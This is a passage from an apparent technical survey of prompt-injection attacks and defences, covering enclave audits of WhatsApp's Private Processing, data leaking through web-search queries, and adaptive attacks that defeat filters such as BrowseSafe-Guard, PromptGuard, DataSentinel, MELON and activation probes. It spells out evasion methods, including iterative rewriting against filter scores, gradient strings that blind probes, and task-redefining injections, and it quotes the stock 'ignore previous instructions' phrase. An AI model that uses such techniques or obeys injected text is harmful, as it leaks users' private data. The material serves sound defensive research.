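Attestation can expose a dishonest operator only if the measurement covers everything that affects the system's behaviour. The second review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), focused mainly on this requirement. It lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high severity, and none of the issue titles mentions prompt injection.

The most instructive one is in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used one of those settings to make the enclave load extra code, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Trail of Bits' example is code that records every message. The same access would presumably have let an insider add text to a user's prompt, the attack NCC Group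 considered unworkable. NCC Group had also noticed unmeasured settings, but rated them a low risk and discussed them mainly as a network configuration issue.

Other serious flaws would have let a dishonest host read the enclave's memory through a fake hardware device, or let an attacker who had broken into an enclave once reuse its old attestation indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. The eight it left unfixed were all of low or informational severity. The fixes matter to anyone worried about Meta or its staff, but they would not help the tenants, whose attacker never touches the hardware.

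A low rating from NCC Group can describe an attack that is difficult but would do serious damage if it succeeded. NCC Group rated the link attack low overall, with high impact and low exploitability. Both firms also found that WhatsApp didn't properly verify the security patch level of the AMD processor's firmware. NCC Group gave this flaw the same scores as the link attack, while Trail of Bits rated it high.

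### Private Processing in late 2026

Meta has expanded the system since the reviews. In May 2026 it launched Incognito Chat, a temporary private conversation with its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes the feature as built on Private Processing and available in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Chan (2026) reports in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* that Meta presented it as a response to worries about the sensitive things people tell chatbots.

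The table compares the summariser that NCC Group reviewed with the platform described in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical white paper last updated on 20 October 2026.

| | Summariser, first half of 2025 | Private Processing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Summaries of messages | Summaries, writing suggestions and conversations with Meta AI |
| Model | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Not named; Meta keeps its models private and logs their hashes |
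| What the model can read | One batch of messages | Depending on the feature, messages, an ongoing conversation and web search results |
| Tools | None | Web search, which the user can turn off |
| Images | Not sent; Android included captions | The paper counts media as messages but doesn't state that a model reads images |

Web search is the most important change for prompt injection. When a question needs current information, such as a sports score, a model in the enclave writes a search query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The enclave sends the query as readable text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to an outside search engine. The results return to the enclave, where the model uses them in its answer.

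This is a tool call, so NCC Group's reason for expecting nothing worse than an incorrect summary doesn't apply to features with search. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and gives prompt injection as one reason for the second limit. But five full queries hold 500 characters, and one is long enough for a diagnosis, a home address or the tenants' settlement figure. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, but this gives little protection if the query contains the user's name.

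Elsewhere in the white paper, Meta answers the threat of prompt injection by stating that features built on Private Processing "do not share any data with anyone else". That is hard to reconcile with its description of search, in which data goes to Meta and a search company. An ordinary attacker, such as the landlord's agent, would gain less from this because they couldn't simply read the query. But the enclave exists to exclude Meta, and an injection that put private messages into a search query would send them to Meta as readable text.

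The app shows users each search query that a response relied on. Users can also turn on reports that record what Private Processing received, what it answered and which searches it made. These records give a victim better evidence than Ruth had, and a researcher could use them to look for suspicious searches. They don't stop the first leak, because the query has already been sent by the time the answer appears.

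How much a search could leak depends on what else the model has read. In an Incognito Chat, that would mainly be what the user has typed. In July 2026, Sobotka (2026) reported in *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme* that WhatsApp was testing Side Chat, which lets a user consult Meta AI privately about a conversation. TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) covers the same test. If Side Chat could also search the web, the model could read other people's messages and send information out of the enclave in the same request. The newcomer in the tenants' group might then be able to extract information without the victim tapping anything, though it would still end up with Meta and the search company.

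Conversations also weaken one of the summariser's protections. The enclave still discards each request after processing it, but the phone resends the conversation history with every new message. An injection that shapes one of the assistant's replies could therefore influence later ones, because the model receives that reply again as part of the history.

The white paper mentions models that classify their inputs and lists a log for the thresholds of "integrity checks", but it doesn't state whether any of these checks looks for prompt injection. Meta can update the checks without releasing a new version of the app, because phones accept any component with a current signature from Cloudflare. But Meta has deliberately hidden from itself both the classifiers' results and the size of the traffic to them, so it would have trouble counting their mistakes on real conversations.

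NCC Group warned that an attacker with no access to the chat could hide instructions in an ordinary-looking picture, perhaps a joke that people like to share, and wait for an unsuspecting member to post it. A model that read the picture might then put a link that leaks data in its summary. Members could notice suspicious instructions in visible text, but they wouldn't see the ones hidden in the picture. In 2025 the summariser didn't process images, and the reviewers judged that it wasn't vulnerable to this attack.

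That may have changed. *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026) described Incognito Chat as text-only at launch. The October white paper includes calls and media in the term "messages", and explains how a phone and an enclave can agree on keys for live audio or video. Meta has evidently prepared the platform to carry more than text, but the paper doesn't confirm that any model in it accepts pictures.

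Web search has meanwhile opened a similar route that doesn't need images. An outsider may have written the web page, and the user sees the assistant's answer but may not read the page itself. An attacker would have to get a hostile page into the results of a search made by the victim's assistant, which is harder to aim at a particular person than a message in a group. Stolen data could then leave in another search query or, if the app made addresses in the assistant's replies tappable, in the same kind of link that Meta removed from summaries.

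## BrowseSafe-Guard: what a filter for web pages caught and missed

A browser agent is a model that opens sites, clicks buttons and fills in forms for its user, often with access to the user's accounts. It reads strangers' pages all day, whereas WhatsApp's assistant encounters a hostile page only occasionally, through web search. Perplexity, the AI search company that makes the Comet browser, has built input filters for browser agents and published detailed tests of them. The newest filter, BrowseSafe-Guard, comes from the October 2026 paper *BrowseSafe++* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. In one test it blocked 94.53% of the original hostile pages, but an attacker who had up to 64 attempts at each task and could revise the page after each failure still succeeded on 84.18% of the tasks, and an enclave wouldn't change either result.

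### Where the filter sits

A browser agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a page, the browser carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. A complex task can take hundreds of these steps. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Perplexity's earlier filter, puts the check at the point where a tool returns a result. Developers mark every tool that can return outside text, including tools for email, calendars and uploaded files. The filter checks the results of those tools but not the results of a tool like a calculator.

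The filter gets the raw page, because an injection could already have influenced a summary by the agent's own model. When the filter flags a page, the agent instead receives a short notice explaining what happened, since it might retry after an empty result as it would after a technical fault. The notice leaves out the details of the injection, partly so that the agent doesn't follow the injected instructions while describing them to the user, and partly so that an attacker can't use the agent's reply to improve the next attempt. Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard with the same basic arrangement, and the agent carried on with its task after each notice.

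A separate filter can be useful even if the agent's own model is good at recognising injections. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on them. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 74% of those, the same model had correctly flagged the page when asked only to look for attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about a fifth of the pages.

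### Training on pairs of pages

Ordinary web pages are full of instructions, from "click here to continue" to the steps of a recipe, and a filter has to let those through. It also has to learn to recognise the attacks themselves. If the hostile pages in its training data came mostly from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, it might learn to recognise forums instead.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by building 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are the same except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections come from pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. An existing classifier and a set of search patterns picked out about 1.09 million candidate pages after deduplication. Three language models voted twice on every candidate, and 58,036 pages got the required four votes out of six. Another model rewrote the text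 around each injection to remove personal information but left the injection unchanged. After further checks, 32,187 of these pairs remained. The other 6,488 pairs reuse injections from Perplexity's earlier benchmark.

BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small classifiers, one for text and one for screenshots, each with 0.8 billion parameters. They learned from 29,500 of the pairs. Training penalises a classifier for getting either page in a pair wrong, and adds a penalty that depends on the gap *d* between the hostile page's score and its harmless twin's. For the text classifier, the added penalty is proportional to ln(1 + e^(0.5 − *d*)). This logarithm is 0.85 when the hostile page scores 0.2 higher and 0.08 when it scores 3 higher. Since the two pages differ only in the injection, the classifier can't widen the gap by learning about topic or layout.

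In use, the text classifier divides a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and scores each one. The page gets the highest score, so a long, harmless article around a hostile sentence doesn't lower the result. But an instruction whose parts are far apart on the page could still score low in every window. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the earlier filter, which also split long pages.

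BrowseSafe-Guard is small enough to make screening every page practical. On a rented graphics processor, it cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general-purpose models. It checked a page in Markdown in about a twelfth of a second.

### Page formats, languages and wording

Agents receive web pages in different forms. HTML is the page's source code. Markdown keeps the text and marks headings and links with simple symbols. An accessibility tree is a structured list of the page's contents, like the one browsers prepare for screen readers. Other agents receive only a screenshot. Chen and colleagues prepared every page in all four forms and tested the detectors on 9,175 pairs that BrowseSafe-Guard hadn't been trained on.

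The table compares BrowseSafe-Guard with two OpenAI models given written instructions for spotting injections. The miss rates are calculated from the accuracy and false positive rates that Chen and colleagues published.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Missed 2.1% of injections; blocked 1.4% of harmless pages | Missed 6.2%; blocked 7.4% | Missed 8.1%; blocked 5.8% |
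| GPT-6 Astra | Missed 3.5%; blocked 14.3% | Missed 3.3%; blocked 15.1% | Missed 3.9%; blocked 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Missed 2.4%; blocked 21.0% | Missed 2.9%; blocked 21.2% | Missed 3.2%; blocked 19.1% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has the best overall balance in every format. Outside HTML, the larger models catch more injections but wrongly block too many harmless pages. A browser agent that refused to read one harmless page in seven would be frustrating to use. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 blocked fewer than 5% of harmless pages but missed a fifth or more of the injections. On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard missed about 7% of injections and wrongly blocked 6% of harmless pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the four general models in that test, missed about 17% and wrongly blocked 28%.

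Developers can adjust BrowseSafe-Guard's threshold. When set to allow fewer false positives, it blocked under 1% of harmless Markdown pages but missed about 16% of the injections. In HTML, the same change led it to miss very few additional injections.

The format also affects which attacks get through. In Markdown, detectors' recall (the share of injections they caught) dropped by only 4 percentage points for attacks that tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. It dropped by 14 to 16 points for attacks that assign the agent a new role, tempt it with supposedly available tools or try to change its preferences. Checking several formats would catch more injections. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, caught 74% in its best single format and 88% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted, though false alarms from all three would also have counted.

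Much less is known about how detection varies by language. The benchmark includes pages in more than 70 languages, and in about a quarter of the page-injection pairs, the two share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. But Chen and colleagues don't report detection scores by language. About 89% of the injections contain English, and only 73 in the test set contain Chinese, so missing all 73 would raise a detector's overall miss rate by less than one percentage point.

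The earlier benchmark did test detectors on injections in languages other than English, which were the hardest of its 11 attack types to detect. Detectors averaged 76% balanced accuracy on them (the mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages let through). The earlier BrowseSafe filter scored 82% on them, compared with 96% on attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions. An attacker could exploit that difference by running an injection through a translation program.

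In the same experiments, detectors averaged about 85% on injections with blunt commands and about 75% on those written to pass as ordinary business text. They also did better on injections in a page's hidden code than on ones a model had worked into a visible paragraph. The stranger who wrote to Ruth hid his message in white text, which might have helped a filter find it, but his polite explanation about an audit would have been harder to catch. *BrowseSafe++* classes about 96% of its injections as explicit, so it has few tests with subtler wording.

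This is partly because of how Chen and colleagues found the injections. A page could enter the new collection only if Perplexity's existing classifier or search patterns flagged it and it then won a majority of votes. The benchmark would therefore leave out any injection subtle enough to escape those checks, so the miss rates in the table are probably too low for carefully worded attacks.

BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage over the general models because it was trained on pairs from the same collection as the test. When Zhang and colleagues trained the earlier filter without certain kinds of example, it still worked well on unfamiliar websites. But its F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.905 to 0.788 for injections in unfamiliar parts of a page. New combinations of attack type, placement and goal kept appearing through 2026.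 Chen and colleagues dated the injections so that others can test detectors on attacks newer than the detectors' training data, but they don't report such a test of BrowseSafe-Guard.

### An attacker with 64 attempts

All of those scores are for fixed injections. For the adaptive test, Chen and colleagues gave 1,024 tasks from the benchmark to an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each task took place in a sandbox, a closed test environment with files, mail, messages and invented private data. The attacker had a fixed goal for each task, and a verifier checked the agent's answer and any changes in the sandbox to decide whether the attack had met that goal.

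The first attempt used the original injection. If that failed, a critic language model analyzed the agent's actions, and another model rewrote the injection. The rewrite could change the injection's wording, formatting and position on the page, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The sandbox reset before each attempt, and the search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts. In the protected runs, BrowseSafe-Guard checked each page in Markdown before the agent read it.

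| | Without the filter | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, one attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success rate, up to 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success rate, up to 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Same, for goals that require changing files, messages or other stored data | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Average attempts per task, counting a failed search as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |
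| Legitimate tasks completed with no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The original injections succeeded only 4.00% of the time even on the unprotected agent. The filter blocked nearly 95% of them, but the success rate fell only to 1.37%. A proportional drop would have brought it to around 0.2%. Either the injections that the filter missed were unusually effective, or some attacks succeeded even though the filter blocked the page.

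The second explanation is possible because an attack can succeed even when the filter blocks the page. With the filter in place, the attacker eventually succeeded on 862 tasks. The successful page had passed the filter on 848 of them and had been blocked on the other 14. Chen and colleagues don't describe all 14, but they say that some involved disrupting the user's task. If an attacker wants to stop an agent from summarising an article, the filter may do that itself by replacing the article with a notice. The 1.37% first-attempt rate also corresponds to 14 tasks, but the paper doesn't connect the two figures.

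### From 5% of pages to 84% of tasks

The filter let through 5.47% of the original pages. This can be compatible with a success rate of 84.18%, because a filter that stops nearly every page can still fail on nearly every task if the attacker can keep trying new versions. As a simplified example, suppose each new version of a page had an independent 5.47% chance of passing. The probability that at least one of 64 versions would pass is then 1 − 0.9453⁶⁴, or about 97%.

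Real attempts aren't independent. Treating them as independent gives only a 36% chance that any of eight versions would pass the filter, but the attacker succeeded on 60% of the tasks within eight attempts. The revised versions must have passed much more often than the originals. The model that wrote them could see how earlier attempts had failed and keep whatever had brought the attack closer to its goal.

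After 64 attempts, the calculation overestimates success instead, predicting that 97% would pass the filter when 84% succeeded. An injection that passes the filter succeeds only if the agent follows it all the way to the attacker's goal, such as finding a particular file and sending it to a particular address. Even without a filter, every attempt failed on 6.45% of the tasks. Some tasks may also have been hard to attack in any wording the filter would accept. If so, one failed attempt makes the next more likely to fail, and further attempts help less than the calculation assumes.

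Chen and colleagues tested the filter with only one agent, Flash-Lite, and the choice of agent made a larger difference than the filter did. On the same number of tasks, with up to 64 attempts and no filter, attacks succeeded 30.66% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.23% of the time against GPT-5.5. Adding BrowseSafe-Guard to either agent might well lower those rates, but the Flash-Lite results don't show by how much.

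The input format may also have made the filter less accurate. BrowseSafe-Guard makes far fewer mistakes on HTML than on Markdown, and Zhang and colleagues advise users of the earlier model to give it the full HTML because extracted text may reduce its accuracy. A filter given the HTML of every page might have stopped more of the revised attacks, although the attacker would then have adapted to that filter.

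### Finished tasks and hijacked agents

Among the goals that required a change to stored data, 194 attacks succeeded against the protected agent, and in 182 of them the agent also completed the user's task. A user would therefore be unlikely to notice such an attack by seeing that the agent had failed to do what they asked.

This happened to Ruth, whose morning summary was good except that it left out the theft. An injection can add a step, such as saving a false note in the agent's memory or sending a file, while the agent still completes the user's request. A clever attacker would prefer this, because a correct answer gives the user no reason to investigate. A developer who monitors an agent only by counting completed tasks would record nearly all of these 194 attacks as successfully completed tasks.

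The filter also wrongly flagged 6.93% of the clean pages, about 71 of the 1,024, and the agent completed 68 fewer legitimate tasks than it had without the filter. The two counts are close because an agent usually can't answer a question about a page it isn't allowed to read. On the real web, where hostile pages are rare, false alarms would make up a larger share of all blocks than they did in this test.

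### Which attackers the filter stops

BrowseSafe-Guard stopped most of the unrevised attacks, and it raised the average number of attempts in a search from 10 to 17. The filter helped most against attackers who could make only a few attempts. It lowered the attack success rate by nearly 19 percentage points at eight attempts and by about 9 at 64.

Many people who put injections on websites today don't seem to revise them. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some other sources and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common was a command to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. Some others came from site owners trying to keep AI systems away from their content. When Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections on 13 models, the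 models complied in at most 8% of trials with plain text and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its structure.

Google found much the same in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Most of the injections in its sweep of the public web were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions to AI systems about how to treat a page. The few that tried to steal data were crude. Both searches began with known phrases, so they would have missed anything carefully reworded, and Google's search excluded most social media. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and it expects attacks to become more sophisticated as automation makes them cheaper.

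A lightweight filter against these copied attacks is worth having for an agent that reads thousands of pages, because each attack has a small chance of working but the agent will meet many of them. The filter should also help against an attacker who gets only one or two chances at a particular victim, for example because a blocked page would alert the victim's employer. The attacker in the test, by contrast, could fail 63 times on a task without anyone noticing.

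It offers much less protection against an attacker who can practise in private. The critic in Chen and colleagues' test could study what the agent had done, while the owner of a hostile website normally sees only the requests that reach their own server. But an attacker could often get similar feedback by subscribing to the same product and pointing it at test pages. They then need to publish only the version that works, so the victim's filter receives a single attempt.

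Publishing a filter makes it even easier for attackers to practice against it. Zhang and colleagues released the weights of the earlier BrowseSafe model, so anyone can test pages against it offline, as often as they like and without Perplexity seeing the failures. If an enclave provider publishes the exact filter version that attestation covers, customers can check it more thoroughly, but attackers can also practice against it.

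## Twelve published defences retested against attackers who adapt

BrowseSafe-Guard failed on 84% of tasks once an attacker could keep revising the page, and older defences have fared about as badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, retested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers have since proposed filters that read the main model's internal state, and combinations of detectors that fail for different reasons. They report much better results, but nobody appears to have attacked these newer designs as hard.

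### How the retest worked

Nasr and colleagues objected to how developers usually test their own defences. Many run a fixed list of known attacks, and others run a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. For the retest, they assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, which is the normal assumption in computer security.

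In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed some texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, kept the best and revised them. In the search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions after reading earlier attempts, and a critic model scored them from 1 to 10. The reinforcement learning attack also updated the attacking model's weights based on what worked. A third method, gradient search, uses a model's internals to calculate which tokens to swap. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

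Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks such as handling email and booking travel, and the injection arrives in a tool's output. The search attack could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios, and succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

Eight of the twelve defences were not conventional input filters:

| Defence | Approach | Result of the adaptive attack |
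|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside text | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Success in every case tested |
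| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a hidden test | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice, with different requests, and compares its tool calls | 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The defences had done very well in earlier tests. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate against AgentDojo's static attacks, and DataSentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no injections. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching before they let the attacks adapt.

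### The four input filters

The other four defences were filters that inspect text separately from the main model. The security company Protect AI makes the Protect AI Detector, Meta makes PromptGuard, and Google sells Model Armor. PIGuard comes from a 2025 research paper, and its developers wanted fewer false positives. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

| Filter | Success of a static attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
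|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard did best against both kinds of attack, but the agent it protected completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected one. Some of its resistance may come from blocking so much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would survive tuning the filter to an acceptable false positive rate. PromptGuard hardly interfered with ordinary work but stopped few attacks. The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks because the filter wrongly flagged the secret the attacker was after as an attack and removed it.

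The results also depended on the agent. Against GPT-5 Mini with no filter, the static attack never worked, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who ran only the static test might have concluded that GPT-5 Mini didn't need a filter. PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate to 49% and Model Armor cut it to 56%, but PromptGuard left it at 75%.

The human competitors collectively beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. A larger share of submissions often succeeded with a filter in place than without one. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 24% of submissions got past PromptGuard, while 9% succeeded in the same scenario with no filter. This is only weak evidence that filters make attacks easier, because competitors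 varied greatly in skill and could submit as often as they liked.

### Why the filters missed so much

Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office instructions. Some cited a company policy, and others presented the attacker's task as a step required before the user's task. A filter that has only the text to go on can't check whether the policy exists or whether the user would want the step done. The same problem applies to the stranger's paragraph to Ruth, because her real accountant might ask for the valuation in nearly the same words, with a different address. A filter that blocked one message on its wording would probably block the other.

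The filters' small size is another weakness. Protect AI's filter, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all fine-tuned BERT-type models, which are tiny by current standards. The PromptGuard version in the human competition had 86 million parameters. A large model may correctly interpret an indirect request, an uncommon language or an encoded message that a small classifier hasn't been trained to recognise. A bigger filter should help with disguised meaning, but it wouldn't establish whether a plainly worded request is legitimate.

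The attackers also had unusually good feedback. Their search program received each filter's confidence score, which showed when a failed attempt had come close. Someone emailing Ruth wouldn't see that score but could compute it for the Protect AI and Meta filters, because their weights are public, as are those of Perplexity's earlier filter.

Attackers who practise in private can succeed on their first attempt. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacking model that could see only the defended system's outputs. They trained it on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 datasets, 12 of them new to it. Its first attempt succeeded 87% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 4% for simply inserting the attacker's instruction. Yin and colleagues also attacked PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel.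 None of the defences they tested kept attack success low without badly damaging performance on ordinary tasks.

### Defences that rest on a secret

DataSentinel tests how outside text affects a separate language model, rather than judging the wording directly. It gives the model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text. DataSentinel treats the text as safe if the model repeats the key. A failure to repeat it presumably means that something in the text distracted the model. The developers trained this model against simulated attackers so that an injection would distract it easily.

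The flaw is that an attacker who doesn't know the key can still write text that changes what the main model does but leaves the checking model able to repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker by rewarding both effects at once. Its most effective texts redefined the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so that a request to judge a message's sentiment became a request to classify it as spam. The main model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence, and DataSentinel never detected the attack.

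A secret key works in cryptography because a long key is impractical to guess and there is no other way in. An attacker can get past DataSentinel without learning its key, because injected text passes the test as long as the detector still repeats the key in its output. The attack would therefore work just as well if an enclave hid the key even from the server's operator.

MELON has a similar weakness. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON attributes it to the outside text, because the second run lacked the user's request. The search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, even though the attacker knew nothing about MELON's design. Some injections happened to work only when the user's request was present. Once the attacker knew how MELON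 worked, it could deliberately write such injections, and the success rate rose to 95%.

### Several filters at once

An obvious response is to use more than one filter. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of injections. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% get past all three, but if they all miss the same politely worded business requests, 10% still do. Three of the filters in the retest were built on similar models and trained on similar examples, so there was little reason to expect their misses to be independent.

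Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working when they combined several guardrails, though they don't give success rates for combinations of filters. The closest figures come from pairing each filter with the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The search attack succeeded 64% of the time against PIGuard with MetaSecAlign and 61% against PIGuard with the original Llama. Against Model Armor, it succeeded 82% of the time with either model. Adding a resistant model therefore did not lower the final success rate, but it slowed the attacker, raising the median number of queries from 45 to 93 with PIGuard and from 22 to 70 with Model Armor.

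They conclude that filters, which are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, are a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence. That seems fair on this evidence, and BrowseSafe-Guard's results also support it.

### Filters that read the model's internal state

The best reply to the argument about innocent wording is that a filter doesn't have to rely on wording. An injection works only if the main model at some level treats it as an instruction. If this produces a recognisable pattern in the model's activations, a probe could detect it even when the wording looks innocent.

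Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a probe on this idea in *PIShield*. They run the outside text through an ordinary chat model, by default Llama 3.1 8B, and take the numbers that one layer produces at the final token. A simple classifier uses a sum of these numbers, with learned weights, to decide whether the text contains an instruction. Zou and colleagues trained it on 20,000 texts, half of them with an instruction inserted. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts on average and missed 1.4% of injections. The method didn't work on the version of Llama that Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions, which supports the idea that the probe relies on what the model has learned about instructions.

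They then gave an attacker full access to the main model, the detection model and the classifier. The attacker used gradient search to minimise −ln(1 − *p*) + *L*, where *p* is the classifier's estimated probability that the text contains an injection and *L* measures how far the main model is from producing the attacker's desired answer. The first term falls from 3.0 to 0.05 as *p* falls from 95% to 5%, so the attacker gains by making the text look harmless. PIShield still missed only 0 to 2% of the attacks on four benchmarks. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict, because the classifier is also more likely to identify text as an instruction when it steers the main model more strongly.

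*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later design, measures attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. A model has many attention heads, and each distributes its weight differently. For each head, BASIS divides the attention given to the developer's instructions by the total given to the instructions and the outside text. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the instructions and 20% to an email, the ratio is 0.75. An injection tends to lower some of these ratios.

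BASIS feeds the ratios to two probes. One estimates whether the text contains an injection, and the other whether the model will follow it. BASIS blocks the text only if both estimates are high, so a user can still get a summary of an email whose injection would have failed. In one set of tests with the model Qwen3-8B, other detectors blocked at least 86% of the texts whose injections would have failed. BASIS blocked at most 12% of them, and no more than 3.8% of all attacks both got past it and worked.

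Its results under adaptive attack were less consistent. Qin and colleagues let attackers see the probes' scores and tried two search methods against each probe. Three of the four combinations produced no successful attacks. In the fourth, gradient search against the probe that predicts obedience, 12 of 50 attacks (24%) succeeded. The tests covered only one model and one task, and with 50 attacks per combination, even zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%.

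*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) adds evidence that an attacker can both hide from a probe and control the model. The paper's probe caught every injection in a test where it was allowed to flag 5% of harmless texts. A gradient search then found a single string of tokens that could be added to many injections. With the string added, the probe caught only 47.5% of them, and the model still followed the injected instructions.

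PIShield can miss injections in long documents even when the attacker does not adapt. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on papers, CVs, code changes and email threads up to tens of thousands of tokens long, using injections that claimed to come from someone in authority. PIShield flagged none of the harmless documents but missed 13% of the injections in code reviews, 34% in papers, 45% in CVs and 85% in email threads. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large amount of harmless text may dilute the signal that a defence relies on. DataSentinel wrongly flagged 54% to 100% of the harmless documents, depending on the type.

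### Detectors that fail for different reasons

The string of tokens that helped injections get past the probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* barely affected Protect AI's text filter, which caught 62.5% of the injections without the string and 60% with it. If the two detectors' misses were independent, about 21% of the altered injections would get past both, compared with 52.5% for the probe alone. Using both would also raise more false alarms than using either alone.

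*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, first published in April 2026 and since revised) bases its whole design on this. It argues that making the same detector stronger gives diminishing returns. An attacker who faces several unrelated checks has to get one text past all of them, and a change that gets past one check may trigger another.

Munirathinam's open-source program, prompt-shield, includes some unusual checks. One borrows a method for comparing genetic sequences to find known attack phrases even after someone has replaced words with synonyms. Another looks for a sudden change in writing style, on the theory that an injection adds a second author's writing to the document. A third lowers the blocking threshold for a source whose texts repeatedly score just below it. After ten such texts from one source, the program blocked an eleventh that it would otherwise have passed.

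Near-miss tracking is the most promising of these against an attacker who keeps trying, because rewording the text doesn't erase the record of earlier attempts. But an attacker can escape that record by changing the source, and the stranger could easily write to Ruth from a new address. The method also requires storing past requests, which a service like WhatsApp's summariser is designed not to do.

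Single checks did badly against adaptive attacks. Munirathinam wrote 20 attacks with the phrase matcher's published word lists in mind, and the matcher's detection rate fell from 95% to zero. The style check's rate fell from 100% to zero on another 20 attacks, which exploited a limit on the texts it examines. The full program, with 34 detectors, still caught all 20 attacks aimed at the style check. Without its machine-learning classifier, it caught 14, so the simpler checks contributed.

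These attacks targeted only one detector, however, and the other 33 caught them more or less by accident. A serious attacker would target the whole program, a test Munirathinam has left for a later version. The program also did less well on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained injections that matched the tone of the surrounding text. With the machine-learning classifier off, it caught 22 of the 30 injections and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. It caught only one of six attempts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions.

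### How strong were the attackers?

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things.

| Test | What the attacker knew | How the attacker searched | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, four filters | Filter's scores and decisions, agent's behaviour | A language model rewrote the text, with up to 800 queries per scenario | Agent carried out the attacker's task | 71–94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
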